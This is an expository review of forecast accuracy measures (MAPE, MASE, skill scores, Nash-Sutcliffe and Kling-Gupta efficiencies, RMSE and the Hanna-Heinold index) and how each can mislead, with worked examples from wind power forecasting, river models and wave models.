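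Even after the reviewers removed values they considered abnormal, the largest nRMSE among the usable results was more than 17 times the smallest, and the largest nMAE was more than 25 times the smallest. They attribute part of the spread to the forecast horizon, which ranged from 10 minutes to 72 hours. Average errors for forecasts one step ahead were about half those for 24 hours ahead. But the correlation between horizon and error was about 0.4, so a straight-line relationship with horizon accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in error.

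Differences in sites, weather data and methods must explain much of the rest, but inconsistent divisors could also contribute. At a farm that averages 30% of capacity, dividing by mean output instead of capacity makes the error 3.3 times as large for the same forecast. The review cannot separate these causes, so it is good evidence that published errors vary enormously but weak evidence about which methods are best.

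Piotrowski and colleagues want researchers to report nRMSE and nMAE in every paper, explain how they normalised them, preferably by rated power, and include the error of a persistence forecast. Only six of the papers they reviewed gave the persistence error. The reviewers also advise against the mean absolute percentage error, although it was one of the three most used measures.

Yan and Li (2025), in *Standardized Error Evaluation and Decoupling Method for Wind Power Forecasting*, recommend normalised MAE, normalised RMSE and R² for judging overall error. They also ask whether it is fair to compare forecasts from different farms, because differences in wind and turbines affect how accurate each farm's forecasts can be. Dividing the error by capacity adjusts for a farm's size but not for how hard its output is to forecast.

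### Percentage errors near calm

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by its own observation before averaging:

MAPE = 100% × (1/n) Σ |f − o| / o

The mean absolute percentage error is easy to understand and needs no information about the site. For the six hours of wind speeds, it is 13.5%. At the missed peak, the forecast was 3 m/s too low in a wind of 12 m/s. This counts as a 25% error, the same as an error of 1 m/s in a wind of 4 m/s.

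Percentage errors can become very large in light winds. If the forecast is 1.5 m/s and the observation is 0.5 m/s, the error is 200%, although neither speed is enough to turn a turbine. If this hour replaced one of the two perfect forecasts in the example, the MAE would rise from 1.0 to 1.17 m/s, but the MAPE would rise from 13.5% to 47%. In a year of data, a few nearly calm hours can contribute more to the MAPE than all the other hours combined.

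When the observation is zero, the percentage error is infinite, or undefined if the forecast is zero too. Zeros are common in wind power. The Australian farm in Messner and colleagues' experiment produced nothing in almost 9% of its test hours, so MAPE cannot be calculated for its forecasts. An analyst can leave those hours out, but then forecasts of high output during a calm don't affect the score. Yan and Li suggest MAPE for periods of low power because it is sensitive to them, but it is so sensitive that an average error in megawatts over the same hours would be more informative.

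A "symmetric" version divides by the average of forecast and observation instead. For quantities that cannot be negative, its maximum is 200%, so the error no longer grows without limit as the observed wind approaches zero. However, when the observation is zero, every forecast above zero gets 200%, whether it was 0.1 or 10 m/s. Despite its name, the measure also penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. With an observed wind of 10 m/s, a forecast of 5 m/s has an error of 67% and a forecast of 15 m/s an error of 40%. Forecasters still argue about the measure, and in 2025 *Foresight*, a journal of the International Institute of Forecasters, published a special feature on the subject.

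### Why percentage errors reward low forecasts

A non-negative forecast that is too low can have a percentage error of at most 100%, but the error of one that is too high has no limit. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) lists this as a disadvantage of MAPE, and *Errors on percentage errors* traces the observation to a 1985 book by Armstrong.

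Suppose the wind will be either 2 or 8 m/s, with equal probability. The table gives the expected scores of three forecasts.

| Forecast (m/s) | MAE (m/s) | Error / observation | Error / forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 37.5% | 150% |
| 5 | 3 | 93.75% | 60% |
| 8 | 3 | 150% | 37.5% |

All three forecasts have the same MAE. Dividing each error by the observation gives the lowest forecast the best score, because an error of 6 m/s counts as 75% if the observed wind is 8 m/s and as 300% if it is 2 m/s.

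Gneiting gives the general result. Let f(y) be the probability density of the observation y, and x the forecast. The expected percentage error, written as a fraction, is

∫ (|x − y| / y) f(y) dy = ∫ |x − y| [f(y)/y] dy

The right-hand side is an expected absolute error with f(y)/y in place of f(y). Dividing f(y)/y by its integral makes it a probability density. The median minimises expected absolute error, so the best forecast is the median of this new density. It gives more weight to low values than f(y) does, so its median is lower.

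For a roll of a fair die, the weights 1/y are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which add up to 2.45. The running total passes half of that at the second face, so the best forecast under MAPE is 2, although the average roll is 3.5. Kolassa and Martin (2011), in *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)*, also use dice to warn against using MAPE to choose methods or reward forecasters.

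How much this matters for wind depends on how uncertain the forecast is. If a forecaster knows only that speeds follow a Rayleigh distribution with a mean of 8 m/s, the median is 7.5 m/s, but the best forecast under MAPE is 4.3 m/s. A forecast for tomorrow is usually more certain than that. If the likely speeds are lognormal and their natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.3, the best forecast under MAPE is 9% below the median. This distortion is smaller but still large for a wind farm, because power rises steeply with speed.

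In Gneiting's asset-price simulation, the pessimist's percentage error was less than a tenth of the statistician's. Forecasting almost zero every day gave the lowest percentage error, 100%.

### Dividing by the forecast

Dividing by the forecast has the opposite effect. Gneiting shows that the best forecast is then the median of a density proportional to y × f(y), which gives extra weight to high values. In his simulation, the optimist scored better than the statistician on this measure.

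This has become a practical issue in India, where wind and solar farms submit a schedule of their output and can lose revenue if they deviate from it. Until March 2026, the deviation was a percentage of available capacity. CERC's *Order in Petition No. 9/SM/2025* (2026), from the Central Electricity Regulatory Commission, concerns a gradual move to the scheduled output as the divisor. The formula is

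deviation = 100% × (actual − scheduled) / [X × available capacity + (1 − X) × scheduled]

where X is a share set by the regulator. Suppose a farm with 100 MW available schedules 20 MW and delivers 30 MW. With X at 100%, the deviation is 10%, which is just inside the tolerance for wind since April 2026. With X at 60% it is 15%, and with X at zero it is 50%. Dey (2026), in *CERC notifies phased X factor reduction for wind and solar*, reports that X stays at 100% until March 2027 and falls to zero from 2031.

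CERC argues that forecasting has improved, that errors matter more to the grid as wind and solar grow, and that wind and solar farms should gradually face the same rules as conventional power stations. These reasons support stricter limits on deviations, but CERC could also have set such limits in megawatts or as a smaller share of capacity. When deviations are divided by the schedule, a 10 MW error counts as 33% if a farm schedules 30 MW and delivers 20 MW, but 50% if it schedules 20 MW and delivers 30 MW. The percentage therefore favours high schedules, though the farm's incentive also depends on the charges for over- and under-delivery.

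A regional power committee warned CERC that very small schedules, especially near sunrise and sunset, would produce very high percentages. It suggested keeping X at 5% or setting a minimum for the divisor. If the farm schedules 1 MW and delivers 3 MW, an X of 5% reduces the deviation from 200% to 34%.

The order also cites figures from Karnataka's grid operator. Large wind deviations occurred more than 60% of the time when measured against the schedule, but about 26% of the time against available capacity. For solar, the figures were 37% and 2.6%. CERC describes all of these as deviations above 250 MW, which can't be quite right, because a deviation in megawatts doesn't depend on the denominator. The figures support CERC's remark that the choice of denominator "materially affects" the assessment, but they are too unclear to show by how much.

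### The scaled error

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, propose dividing by the error of a naive forecast instead. Their mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is

MASE = MAE of the forecasts / [(1/(m − 1)) Σ |o(t) − o(t−1)|]

The divisor is the average absolute change from one observation to the next over the m earlier observations used to build the model. It equals the MAE of a persistence forecast one step ahead. In the six-hour example above, the changes are 2, 1, 4, 3 and 6 m/s, which average 3.2 m/s. If the observations used to build the model had the same average, the MASE would be 1.0/3.2 = 0.31.

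The MASE divides by an average over a whole record, so one calm hour cannot make it extremely large. It also works for quantities that can be zero or negative. Hyndman and Koehler tested a range of measures on three real series, including sales of a lubricant and monthly returns on Disney shares, and only the MASE was usable for all of them. Since the divisor is fixed before the test, the median remains the best forecast, as it is for the plain MAE. Franses (2015) adds in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* that the MASE fits the standard statistical tests for comparing two forecasts, unlike several other measures.

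For wind, the main weakness of MASE is that its divisor is the error of a persistence forecast only one time step ahead. Suppose a day-ahead forecast has an MAE of 1.6 m/s, and persistence over the same day has an MAE of 3 m/s. The forecast nearly halves the error of persistence, but if the wind changes by an average of 0.8 m/s from one hour to the next, its MASE on hourly data is 2.0, which makes it look worse than naive. If the station records every ten minutes and the average change is 0.4 m/s, the MASE becomes 4.0. Two papers can therefore report very different values only because their data have different time steps.

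The earlier record may also be unrepresentative. A model built on a calm summer and tested in a stormy winter will have a small divisor and a high MASE. A site with very steady wind has a small divisor all year, so it can dominate an average over many sites. Even without such extremes, averaging favours the naive forecast. If a method has half the naive error at one site and twice the naive error at another, its average MASE is 1.25, although the two ratios differ from 1 by the same factor.

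## Skill scores and efficiencies

The MASE compares a forecast's error with a naive forecast's error on earlier data. A skill score usually makes this comparison over the test period and is scaled so that higher is better. The best reason to use a skill score is that it measures only how much a forecast improves on a simple rule.

In the table of normalised errors, the forecast for the trade-wind coast had half the RMSE of the forecast for the exposed ridge. But the coast forecast removed only 36% of the squared error of a constant forecast of the site's mean, while the ridge forecast removed 64%. Ranking the two forecasters by RMSE would therefore favour the one whose site is easier to predict.

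### Choosing the reference

The table scores the six-hour wind speed forecast against four references, using squared error.

| Reference forecast | Hours | Reference's MSE | Forecast's MSE | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed mean, 7 m/s | 1–6 | 7.33 | 2.0 | 0.73 |
| Long-term mean, if it were 9 m/s | 1–6 | 11.33 | 2.0 | 0.82 |
| Observed mean, 7.6 m/s | 2–6 | 6.64 | 2.2 | 0.67 |
| Persistence | 2–6 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 0.83 |

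Persistence needs a previous observation, so it can only start in hour 2. Over the same five hours, the forecast has a skill of 0.67 against the observed mean and 0.83 against persistence. The second row uses a climatology from earlier years, since the mean of the test period isn't known until the period is over. The MSE of this climatology is larger than that of the observed mean by the square of the difference between the two means, here 2² = 4. The forecast appears more skilful against it because these hours were calmer than usual.

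Whether persistence or climatology is harder to beat depends on how closely the wind now resembles the wind at the time of the forecast. Let ρ be the correlation between observations that far apart and s² the variance of the observations. If the mean and variance are stable, climatology has an MSE of s². The error of persistence is the difference between two observations, and the variance of that difference is

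s² + s² − 2ρs² = 2(1 − ρ)s²

Persistence therefore has a lower MSE than climatology when ρ is above 0.5 and a higher one when ρ is below 0.5. At short range ρ is close to 1, so persistence is hard to beat. As the range increases, ρ approaches zero and the MSE of persistence approaches twice that of climatology.

A blend of the mean and the last observation does better than either alone. It starts from the mean and adds ρ times the last observation's deviation from it, which gives an MSE of (1 − ρ²)s².

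| Correlation ρ | Persistence MSE / s² | Climatology MSE / s² | Blend MSE / s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.96 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the blend of persistence and climatology has a skill of 0.25 against either one alone, and issuing it requires no knowledge of meteorology. In the six-hour example, the MSE of persistence was about twice the variance, so successive hours were almost uncorrelated and persistence was easy to beat.

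Real wind power is much more persistent over a few hours. *ECTO*, the neural network for wind power, predicts output for the next four hours in 15-minute steps. The table gives the published Nash-Sutcliffe efficiencies, which use the observed mean as the reference. The blend column is an estimate from the formulas above.

| Wind farm | Persistence NSE | Blend NSE (estimated) | ECTO NSE | ECTO's reduction in MSE from persistence |
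|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 MW | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 14% |
| 66 MW | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 9% |
| 200 MW, Xinjiang | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 11% |

An NSE of 0.88 is only slightly better than the 0.87 from persistence, which repeats the last observation. On the two farms where persistence did best, it had a lower MSE than more than half of the nine established models in the comparison. If the estimates for the blend, a rule with one adjustable number, are about right, the ECTO network would have much less of an advantage over the blend than over persistence. Over eight hours, the NSE of persistence at the 99 MW farm fell to 0.435 and ECTO's MSE was 17% lower than that of persistence, so the network was more useful where persistence was weaker.

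### Strong seasons

A fixed mean is a particularly weak reference where the seasons differ. Suppose the wind at a site averages 10 m/s in the winter half of the year and 6 m/s in the summer half, with a standard deviation of 2 m/s within each. The overall variance is 8 m²/s², of which 4 comes from the weather within each half-year and 4 from the difference between them. A forecaster who knows only the date can remove the second part by forecasting the mean for each half-year, which gives an NSE of 0.5.

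Some rivers are far more seasonal. In a *Technical Note* on river models, Ruzzante, Knoben and colleagues (2025) split the variation in daily flow into three parts: the regular seasonal cycle, slow changes from year to year, and irregular day-to-day variation. They forecast each day of the year with its long-term average and show that the NSE of this forecast equals the seasonal share of the variance. Earlier researchers had found values above 0.8 in some high-mountain catchments. (If the averages come from other years' data, as they should in a fair test, the NSE is somewhat lower.)

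A model's NSE is the average of its NSEs for the three parts, weighted by their shares of the variance. Suppose the shares are 80% seasonal, 15% irregular and 5% year-to-year. A model reproduces the seasons perfectly but has an NSE of 0.4 for the irregular part and −1 for the year-to-year part. Its overall NSE is 0.80 + 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.81, although its predictions of wet and dry years are worse than assuming no change from year to year. Its skill relative to the seasonal averages is only 0.05.

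In simulations from 18 regional and global models, Ruzzante and colleagues found that overall scores were highest in strongly seasonal catchments, but almost all the models were worse at simulating year-to-year variation there. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a high NSE as evidence that a model can predict the effects of climate change.

One response is to use several references. In another *Technical note*, Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues (2026) compared the US National Water Model with 17 simple rules at about 4,900 river gauges. Some rules used only past flows, such as the average for each calendar day. Others multiplied rainfall by the share that usually reaches the river. The most complex of these also smoothed and delayed the result, using two adjustable numbers.

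The comparison found considerable limits to the model's performance in about a third of the basins used to tune it, and in about half of those where its settings came from other basins. These basins only partly overlapped with those where the model's scores were low, so a map of the scores alone would have missed some weaknesses. The test was somewhat unfair to the model because it used daily averages, and the model is mainly meant to predict flood peaks that develop within a day.

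### Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency

Nash and Sutcliffe introduced their score in 1970 for models of river flow. With ō for the mean of the observations, it is

NSE = 1 − Σ (f − o)² / Σ (o − ō)²

The Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency ranges from minus infinity to 1, and a constant forecast of the observed mean scores zero. The scale is lopsided, since a forecast with half the mean squared error of that constant forecast scores 0.5, but one with double the error scores −1. In *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026) point out that the score has no units, so converting both forecasts and observations from metres per second to knots leaves it unchanged. Melsen, Puy and colleagues (2025), in *The rise of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency in hydrology*, link its spread partly to advances in computing and examine the social reasons for its popularity. Koutsoyiannis (2025), in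 *When are models useful?*, defends it as the best metric for judging how appropriate a model is, while granting that it has problems.

NSE must rank forecasts of a single series exactly as MSE and RMSE do, because its divisor is fixed, and this gives a useful check on published tables. At the Xinjiang farm, *ECTO* has a lower MSE than PatchTST, a rival model (0.273 against 0.285), but also a slightly lower NSE (0.707 against 0.708). The paper attributes this to the two measures weighting errors differently, but they cannot do so on the same data. The figures for persistence and most of the other models imply a variance of about 0.975, which would give ECTO an NSE of 0.72.

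Dividing the earlier breakdown of the MSE by the variance of the observations shows what the score rewards. Write α for the ratio of the forecasts' standard deviation to the observations', s(f)/s(o). Then

NSE = 2αr − α² − [bias/s(o)]²

This is the form that Gupta and colleagues used in 2009. Completing the square gives the version that Murphy published in 1988:

NSE = r² − (r − α)² − [bias/s(o)]²

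For the six hours, Murphy's version gives 0.97 − 0.23 − 0.02, which is 0.73 when calculated from the unrounded terms. The first term, the squared correlation, is the highest NSE that could be reached by shifting and rescaling the forecasts. The second and third terms are the reductions due to the forecasts' narrow spread and their bias.

The formulas also show two faults. The spread penalty disappears when α equals r rather than 1, so an imperfect forecast scores best when its spread is narrower than the observed spread. The bias term also shrinks as the observations become more variable. On a river whose flow has a standard deviation of five times its mean, a simulation could average twice the observed flow and lose only 0.04 from its score.

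### Kling-Gupta efficiency

Gupta and colleagues proposed the KGE to treat correlation, spread and mean separately. With β for the mean of the forecasts divided by the mean of the observations, it is

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²]

The square root is the distance from a perfect forecast, for which all three quantities equal 1. Like NSE, the score ranges from minus infinity to 1. For the six hours, r is 0.985, α is 0.508 and β is 0.952, so

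KGE = 1 − √(0.0002 + 0.2425 + 0.0023) = 0.505

Almost all of the loss comes from the narrow spread, which lowered the NSE by less than 0.25. A later version of the KGE replaces α with the ratio of the two coefficients of variation (standard deviation divided by mean). This version gives 0.53 here, so a published KGE is hard to compare with others unless its author names the version.

Many hydrologists treat zero as the dividing line between good and bad for KGE too. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019) show in a *Technical note* that this is a mistake. If someone forecasts the observed mean every time, β is 1 and α is 0. The correlation of a constant is strictly undefined, but the forecasts have no relationship with the ups and downs of the observations, so they set r to 0. Then

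KGE = 1 − √(1 + 1 + 0) = 1 − √2 ≈ −0.41

The observed mean has a KGE of −0.414, so a forecast with a KGE of −0.2 scores higher. With the mean as the reference, the six-hour forecast's KGE of 0.505 becomes a skill of (0.505 + 0.414)/1.414 = 0.65.

To show that the two scores are not interchangeable, Knoben and colleagues created "simulations" by adding a constant to every observed flow in three river records.

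| Coefficient of variation of the river | Simulation too high by | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 39% | −0.95 | 0.61 |
| 2.06 | 40% | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5.00 | 97% | 0.96 | 0.03 |

Correlation and spread are perfect in all three cases, so only the bias lowers the scores. KGE divides the bias by the mean flow, so it gives the first two rivers almost the same score. NSE divides it by the standard deviation, so it gives the steady river a poor score and the other two good ones. Neither measure is wrong in general. Someone who manages a reservoir on the third river would be badly misled by flows that are 97% too high, but someone who forecasts its floods might not care, because the bias is only 0.7 mm a day.

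KGE lets users weight its three parts differently. Knoben and colleagues give a score of 0.81 for the third river when the spread counts five times as much as the bias. The spread was already perfect, so the whole gain comes from shrinking the bias term to a fifth of its size. Keeping the bias weight at 1 and raising the spread weight to 5 would have left the score at 0.03. Reports of weighted scores should therefore include the exact formula.

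Like errors divided by the mean, KGE can also mislead when the mean is close to zero. If winter temperatures average 1°C and a forecast is always one degree too high but otherwise perfect, β is 2 and KGE is 0. For the same forecast in kelvin, β is 275.15/274.15 and KGE is 0.996. NSE is the same in both units, because adding a constant to both series changes neither the errors nor the variance.

Errors that cancel can also raise the KGE. Cinkus, Mazzilli and colleagues (2023) examine this problem in *When best is the enemy of good* and consider it inherent to the score and its variants. For example, suppose a river's flow has a mean and a standard deviation of 100 cubic metres per second in both halves of a record, and a model is always 50 too high in the first half and 50 too low in the second. The model's overall mean is correct, and its KGE is 0.84. If the modeller fully corrects the first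 half, β and the KGE both fall to 0.75, even though half of the error is gone. The NSE rises from 0.75 to 0.875.

Knoben and colleagues add that KGE combines the timing of peaks and the shape of their rise and fall in one correlation. They also note that Gupta and colleagues said their intention was "not to design an improved measure of model performance" but to illustrate problems with fitting models by squared error. Hydrologists adopted KGE to measure performance anyway. The developers of the National Water Model, for example, used it to tune the model.

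### Why one model cannot have the best of both

NSE and KGE favour different forecasts because they treat spread differently. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Kling-Gupta linear regression*, prove that no linear regression fit maximises both scores. Ordinary least squares maximises NSE, and its predictions have the right mean but only r times the observed spread, where r is their correlation with the observations. The regression that maximises KGE has the same mean and correlation, but its predictions are scaled to match the observed spread.

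The formulas above give the size of the trade-off. Least squares gives α = r and β = 1, so NSE is r² and KGE is 1 − √2(1 − r). Kling-Gupta regression gives α = β = 1, so NSE is 2r − 1 and KGE is r.

| Correlation r | NSE, least squares | NSE, Kling-Gupta | KGE, least squares | KGE, Kling-Gupta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
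| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.40 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The choice matters a great deal for weak forecasts but hardly at all for good ones. The bottom row shows that a forecast with a positive KGE can have a larger squared error than a forecast of the observed mean. More data will not remove the conflict. Tyralis and Papacharalampous show that, with more data, each method's scores on training data and on new data approach the same limits, but these limits differ between the two methods.

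If r is 0.7 and least squares predicts a wind 3 m/s above the mean, Kling-Gupta regression predicts 3/0.7 = 4.3 m/s above it. If the linear model is right, the wind on such occasions averages 3 m/s above the mean, so least squares suits a power trader who needs that average. An engineer who wants to know how often the wind at a site exceeds some speed may prefer the Kling-Gupta predictions, because their overall spread is realistic. The proof covers linear regression for a single series, but the same trade-off arises whenever a modeller is free to increase the spread of an imperfect forecast.

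KGE is also awkward to use for fitting a model. With one predictor and a fixed intercept, there may be no best slope, because the score jumps when the slope reaches zero and the predictions become constant.

### The index of agreement

Willmott, who later campaigned against sums of squares, introduced a score in 1981 that contains two of them:

d = 1 − Σ (f − o)² / Σ (|f − ō| + |o − ō|)²

For each hour, the denominator adds the distances of the forecast and the observation from the observed mean. By the triangle inequality, |f − o| can't exceed that sum, so the index lies between 0 and 1, which makes it look easier to read than NSE. Over the six hours, the numerator is 12 and the denominator is 100, so the index is 1 − 12/100 = 0.88.

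In *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement*, Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025) show that the constant forecast with the best index is one standard deviation above or below the mean, rather than the mean itself. These two forecasts tie. The table applies this result to the six hours and adds a forecast that is double the original.

| Forecast | RMSE (m/s) | NSE | KGE | Index of agreement |
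|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.41 | 0.73 | 0.505 | 0.88 |
| 7.0 m/s every hour (the mean) | 2.71 | 0.00 | −0.41 | 0.00 |
| 9.7 m/s every hour | 3.83 | −1.00 | −0.47 | 0.46 |
| Original doubled | 6.35 | −4.50 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Forecasting the mean gives the worst possible index. A constant forecast that is 2.7 m/s too high on average has an index of 0.46, because moving the forecast away from the mean increases the denominator faster than the errors. The doubled forecast has an index of 0.55, even though it is more than 6 m/s too high on average. It also scores better than the mean forecast on KGE, because its timing is excellent and its spread happens to be almost right, but its KGE is much lower than its index.

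Tyralis and Papacharalampous propose a variant with a simpler denominator, which allows an exact formula for the best-fitting linear model. The variant's best constant forecasts are the same two values, so the main fault remains. They also find that fitting a model by the index, by their variant or by squared error gives increasingly similar results as the correlation approaches 1. When they calibrate river models, the three methods perform almost identically. The index is therefore least trustworthy for weak forecasts. Even for good forecasts, its values are so high that a reader used to NSE could easily overrate the forecasts.

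### Williams's critique

In 2025 Williams published a self-described rant titled "Friends don't let friends use NSE or KGE". According to *Comment on Williams (2025)* (Clark, Knoben and colleagues, 2026), Williams argues that both scores confuse a model's accuracy with the variability of the flow, and that hydrologists should judge accuracy by RMSE and MAE instead.

Forecasts that are equally accurate in the ordinary sense can have very different Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies (NSEs), because the NSE depends on how much the observations vary. For example, if forecasts for two sites both have an RMSE of 1.2 m/s, but the wind speed has a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s at one site and 4 m/s at the other, their NSEs are 0.36 and 0.91.

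Clark and colleagues accept that the concern is valid and that researchers often report these scores without much thought. Their most important objection is that RMSE has the same problem in another form. Large errors are more likely where the flow varies more, so a map of RMSE also reflects how difficult each place is to model as well as the quality of the model. In the example at the start of this section, RMSE favoured the coast over the ridge only because the coast's wind hardly changes. Clark and colleagues also object that Williams neglects much of the earlier literature, which may be fair but doesn't affect the argument. Finally, they say that NSE and KGE give researchers a common standard for comparing models, which is useful, but a better score would serve equally well.

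Both sides are right about the measure they criticise. RMSE shows how wrong a forecast is, and NSE shows how its error compares with the natural variation, so neither can replace the other. Reporting the RMSE together with the standard deviation of the observations settles most of the dispute for NSE, because anyone can then calculate

NSE = 1 − (RMSE / s(o))²

This does not work for KGE, which requires the correlation and the two ratios. Those three numbers are more informative than KGE, so there is little reason to publish the score without them.

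### Thresholds for a good score

Researchers often want to judge from a score whether a model is good enough. Knoben and colleagues list many who treated a KGE of zero as a boundary. One group counted a model as successful only in catchments where its KGE was positive, and another switched its maps from red to blue at zero. A third called values between 0 and 0.5 poor. For NSE, hydrologists have published scales of thresholds for different grades of performance.

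Such scales don't account for how hard the forecast was to make. In their experiment with the three rivers, Knoben and colleagues set the pass marks at an NSE of 0.5, which is plausible, and a KGE of 0.3, which is halfway between the mean's score and a perfect one. The steady river fails on NSE and passes on KGE, while the most variable river does the reverse. They call their own choice of thresholds "decidedly poor practice". Persistence would pass the NSE test over four hours at all three wind farms in the *ECTO* comparison, and so would a table of calendar averages on a strongly seasonal river. A ten-day wind forecast with an NSE of 0.2 would fail, though it might be the best available.

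A more defensible pass mark is the score of the best simple rule for that place and lead time. A skill score makes the comparison clear, but it hides how much room for improvement there was. If the simple rule has a KGE of 0.99, a model with a skill score of 0.5 has a KGE of 0.995, and few users would notice the difference. If the rule has a KGE of 0.2, the same skill score means a KGE of 0.6. Readers therefore need the rule's KGE as well as the skill score.

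## Measures that favour forecasts that are too low or too smooth

Correlation ignores bias and amplitude, so it gives a forecaster no reason to get the strength of a gale right. A shared daily or seasonal cycle can also inflate the correlation. At the site in the previous section, the difference between winter and summer makes up half of the variance (4 of 8 m²/s²), so a forecast of only the seasonal mean has a correlation of √0.5 = 0.71 with the observations. A second forecast also gets the seasons right and adds day-to-day changes of a realistic size, but these have a correlation of only 0.2 with the real ones. Its overall correlation is (4 + 0.2 × 4)/8 = 0.6, which is fairly high for a forecast with so little day-to-day skill, but lower than if it had left out the day-to-day changes.

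The usual remedy is to subtract the normal value for the time of year from both forecast and observation before calculating the correlation. In this example, the resulting "anomaly correlation" is 0.2 for the second forecaster. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) uses this measure. Anomaly correlation removes the effect of the seasonal cycle, but it still does not measure errors in amplitude.

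### A wave model with waves 12% too low

The RMSE depends on bias and spread, but it can still favour a forecast that is too low. Mentaschi, Besio and colleagues (2013), in *Problems in RMSE-based wave model validations*, describe how this happened when they tuned a wave model for the Mediterranean. They tried 43 settings on 17 storms and compared the results with measurements from 23 buoys. The table gives the wave-height scores for three settings, which differ in their formulas for how waves grow and lose energy. The normalised RMSE here is the RMSE divided by the root-mean-square of the observations.

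| Setting | Bias / observed mean | Correlation | Normalised RMSE | Hanna-Heinold index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC350 | +2.1% | 0.883 | 0.2864 | 0.3460 |
| BJA | −4.6% | 0.885 | 0.2800 | 0.3502 |
| TC | −11.9% | 0.889 | 0.2798 | 0.3634 |

TC has the lowest normalised RMSE, although its waves are about 12% too low. It also scores better than ACC350 on the time between waves, which it makes 8.4% too short. In *Improving wave model validation based on RMSE*, a set of slides on the same work, Mentaschi, Besio and colleagues add that choosing settings by RMSE led them to settings with a strong low bias.

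To explain this, they start with an unbiased simulation that has the right spread and multiply every value by 1 + b. The correlation r stays the same, but the mean and the spread change together. With ō for the observed mean and s(o) for the observed standard deviation, the MSE becomes

MSE = b²ō² + s(o)² [b² + 2(1 − r)b + 2(1 − r)]

At b = 0, the slope of this expression is 2(1 − r)s(o)², which is positive whenever r is below 1. A slightly negative b therefore lowers the MSE. The lowest value is at

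b = −(1 − r) s(o)² / [ō² + s(o)²]

The gain from a low bias is larger when the correlation is poor and when the observations vary a lot relative to their mean. For the Mediterranean waves, the gain is small. With a correlation of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 70% of the mean, about the highest consistent with the published scores, the best b is −4%. Beyond −8%, the MSE is higher than with no bias. Reducing the waves by 12% would therefore have made the score worse if nothing else had changed, so TC's good RMSE must be partly due to something else, such as its slightly higher correlation.

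### Low forecasts or flat forecasts

Mentaschi and colleagues also show the effect with an artificial series of 120 observations that rise smoothly from 1 to 2 and then fall back. The first forecast is alternately 0.7 too high and 0.7 too low, so it has no bias. Multiplying it by 0.87 makes it 13% too low on average but reduces the normalised RMSE from 0.421 to 0.389.

They conclude that RMSE favours underprediction. A simple test of this is to damp the forecast about its mean, which reduces the spread without creating a bias. The last three rows of the table show this test on the same series.

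| Forecast | Bias | Spread / observed spread | Normalised RMSE | Hanna-Heinold index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2.46 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| Multiplied by 0.87 | −13% | 2.14 | 0.389 | 0.417 |
| Damped by 13% about its mean | 0 | 2.14 | 0.367 | 0.368 |
| Damped by 83% about its mean | 0 | 0.41 | 0.172 | 0.174 |
| Constant at the observed mean | 0 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.191 |

The forecasts in the second and third rows have the same spread, but the unbiased one has a lower RMSE. The improvement therefore came entirely from the smaller spread, and the low bias made the RMSE worse. With the best amount of damping, the normalised RMSE falls to 0.172, less than half the value Mentaschi and colleagues got by multiplying.

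Their warning still matters in practice, because a modeller often can't change the spread alone. A setting that weakens wave growth lowers the average height as well as the peaks, so tuning for RMSE can produce a low bias as a side effect.

Mentaschi and colleagues recommend an index that Hanna and Heinold proposed in 1985 for evaluating air-quality models:

HH = √[Σ (f − o)² / Σ (f × o)]

Scaling the forecasts down shrinks the index's denominator as well as the errors, which offsets the gain. If the unbiased forecast has the right spread, the index is lowest when there is no bias. For the Mediterranean waves, the index ranks ACC350 first and TC last of the three settings.

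The index still ranks the forecasts wrongly in the artificial series, where the original forecast has nearly two and a half times the observed spread. The forecast that is 13% too low still scores slightly better, at 0.417 against 0.421. The heavily damped forecast scores best, so the index does little to discourage smoothing. The published wave-height values are also hard to reconcile. Together with the normalised RMSE, they imply that the root-mean-square height of TC's waves was only 51% of the observed value, although the average was only 12% too low.

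### The double penalty

Smoothing also improves the score when a forecaster is unsure of the timing. Suppose the wind is 6 m/s for ten hours, except for one hour at 11 m/s. One forecast puts the peak an hour late, and another has 6 m/s throughout. The late forecast is 5 m/s too low in the hour of the peak and 5 m/s too high in the next hour. The flat forecast makes only the first of these errors.

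| Forecast | MAE (m/s) | RMSE (m/s) | Highest wind (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak one hour late | 1.0 | 2.24 | 11 |
| No peak | 0.5 | 1.58 | 6 |

Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Switching from RMSE to MAE does not remove it, and here the late forecast's MAE is twice that of the flat one. A crane operator would probably still prefer the late forecast, because it warns of strong wind that day.

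Suppose a forecaster is certain that the peak will come but thinks it is equally likely to come in each of three hours. The next table gives the expected totals over those three hours.

| Forecast | Sum of absolute errors | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Full peak in the middle hour | 6.7 | 33.3 |
| A third of the peak in each hour | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| No peak | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Squared error favours spreading the peak across the three hours by forecasting 7.7 m/s for each, and absolute error favours leaving the peak out. Neither forecast includes an 11 m/s wind, although the forecaster is sure one is coming.

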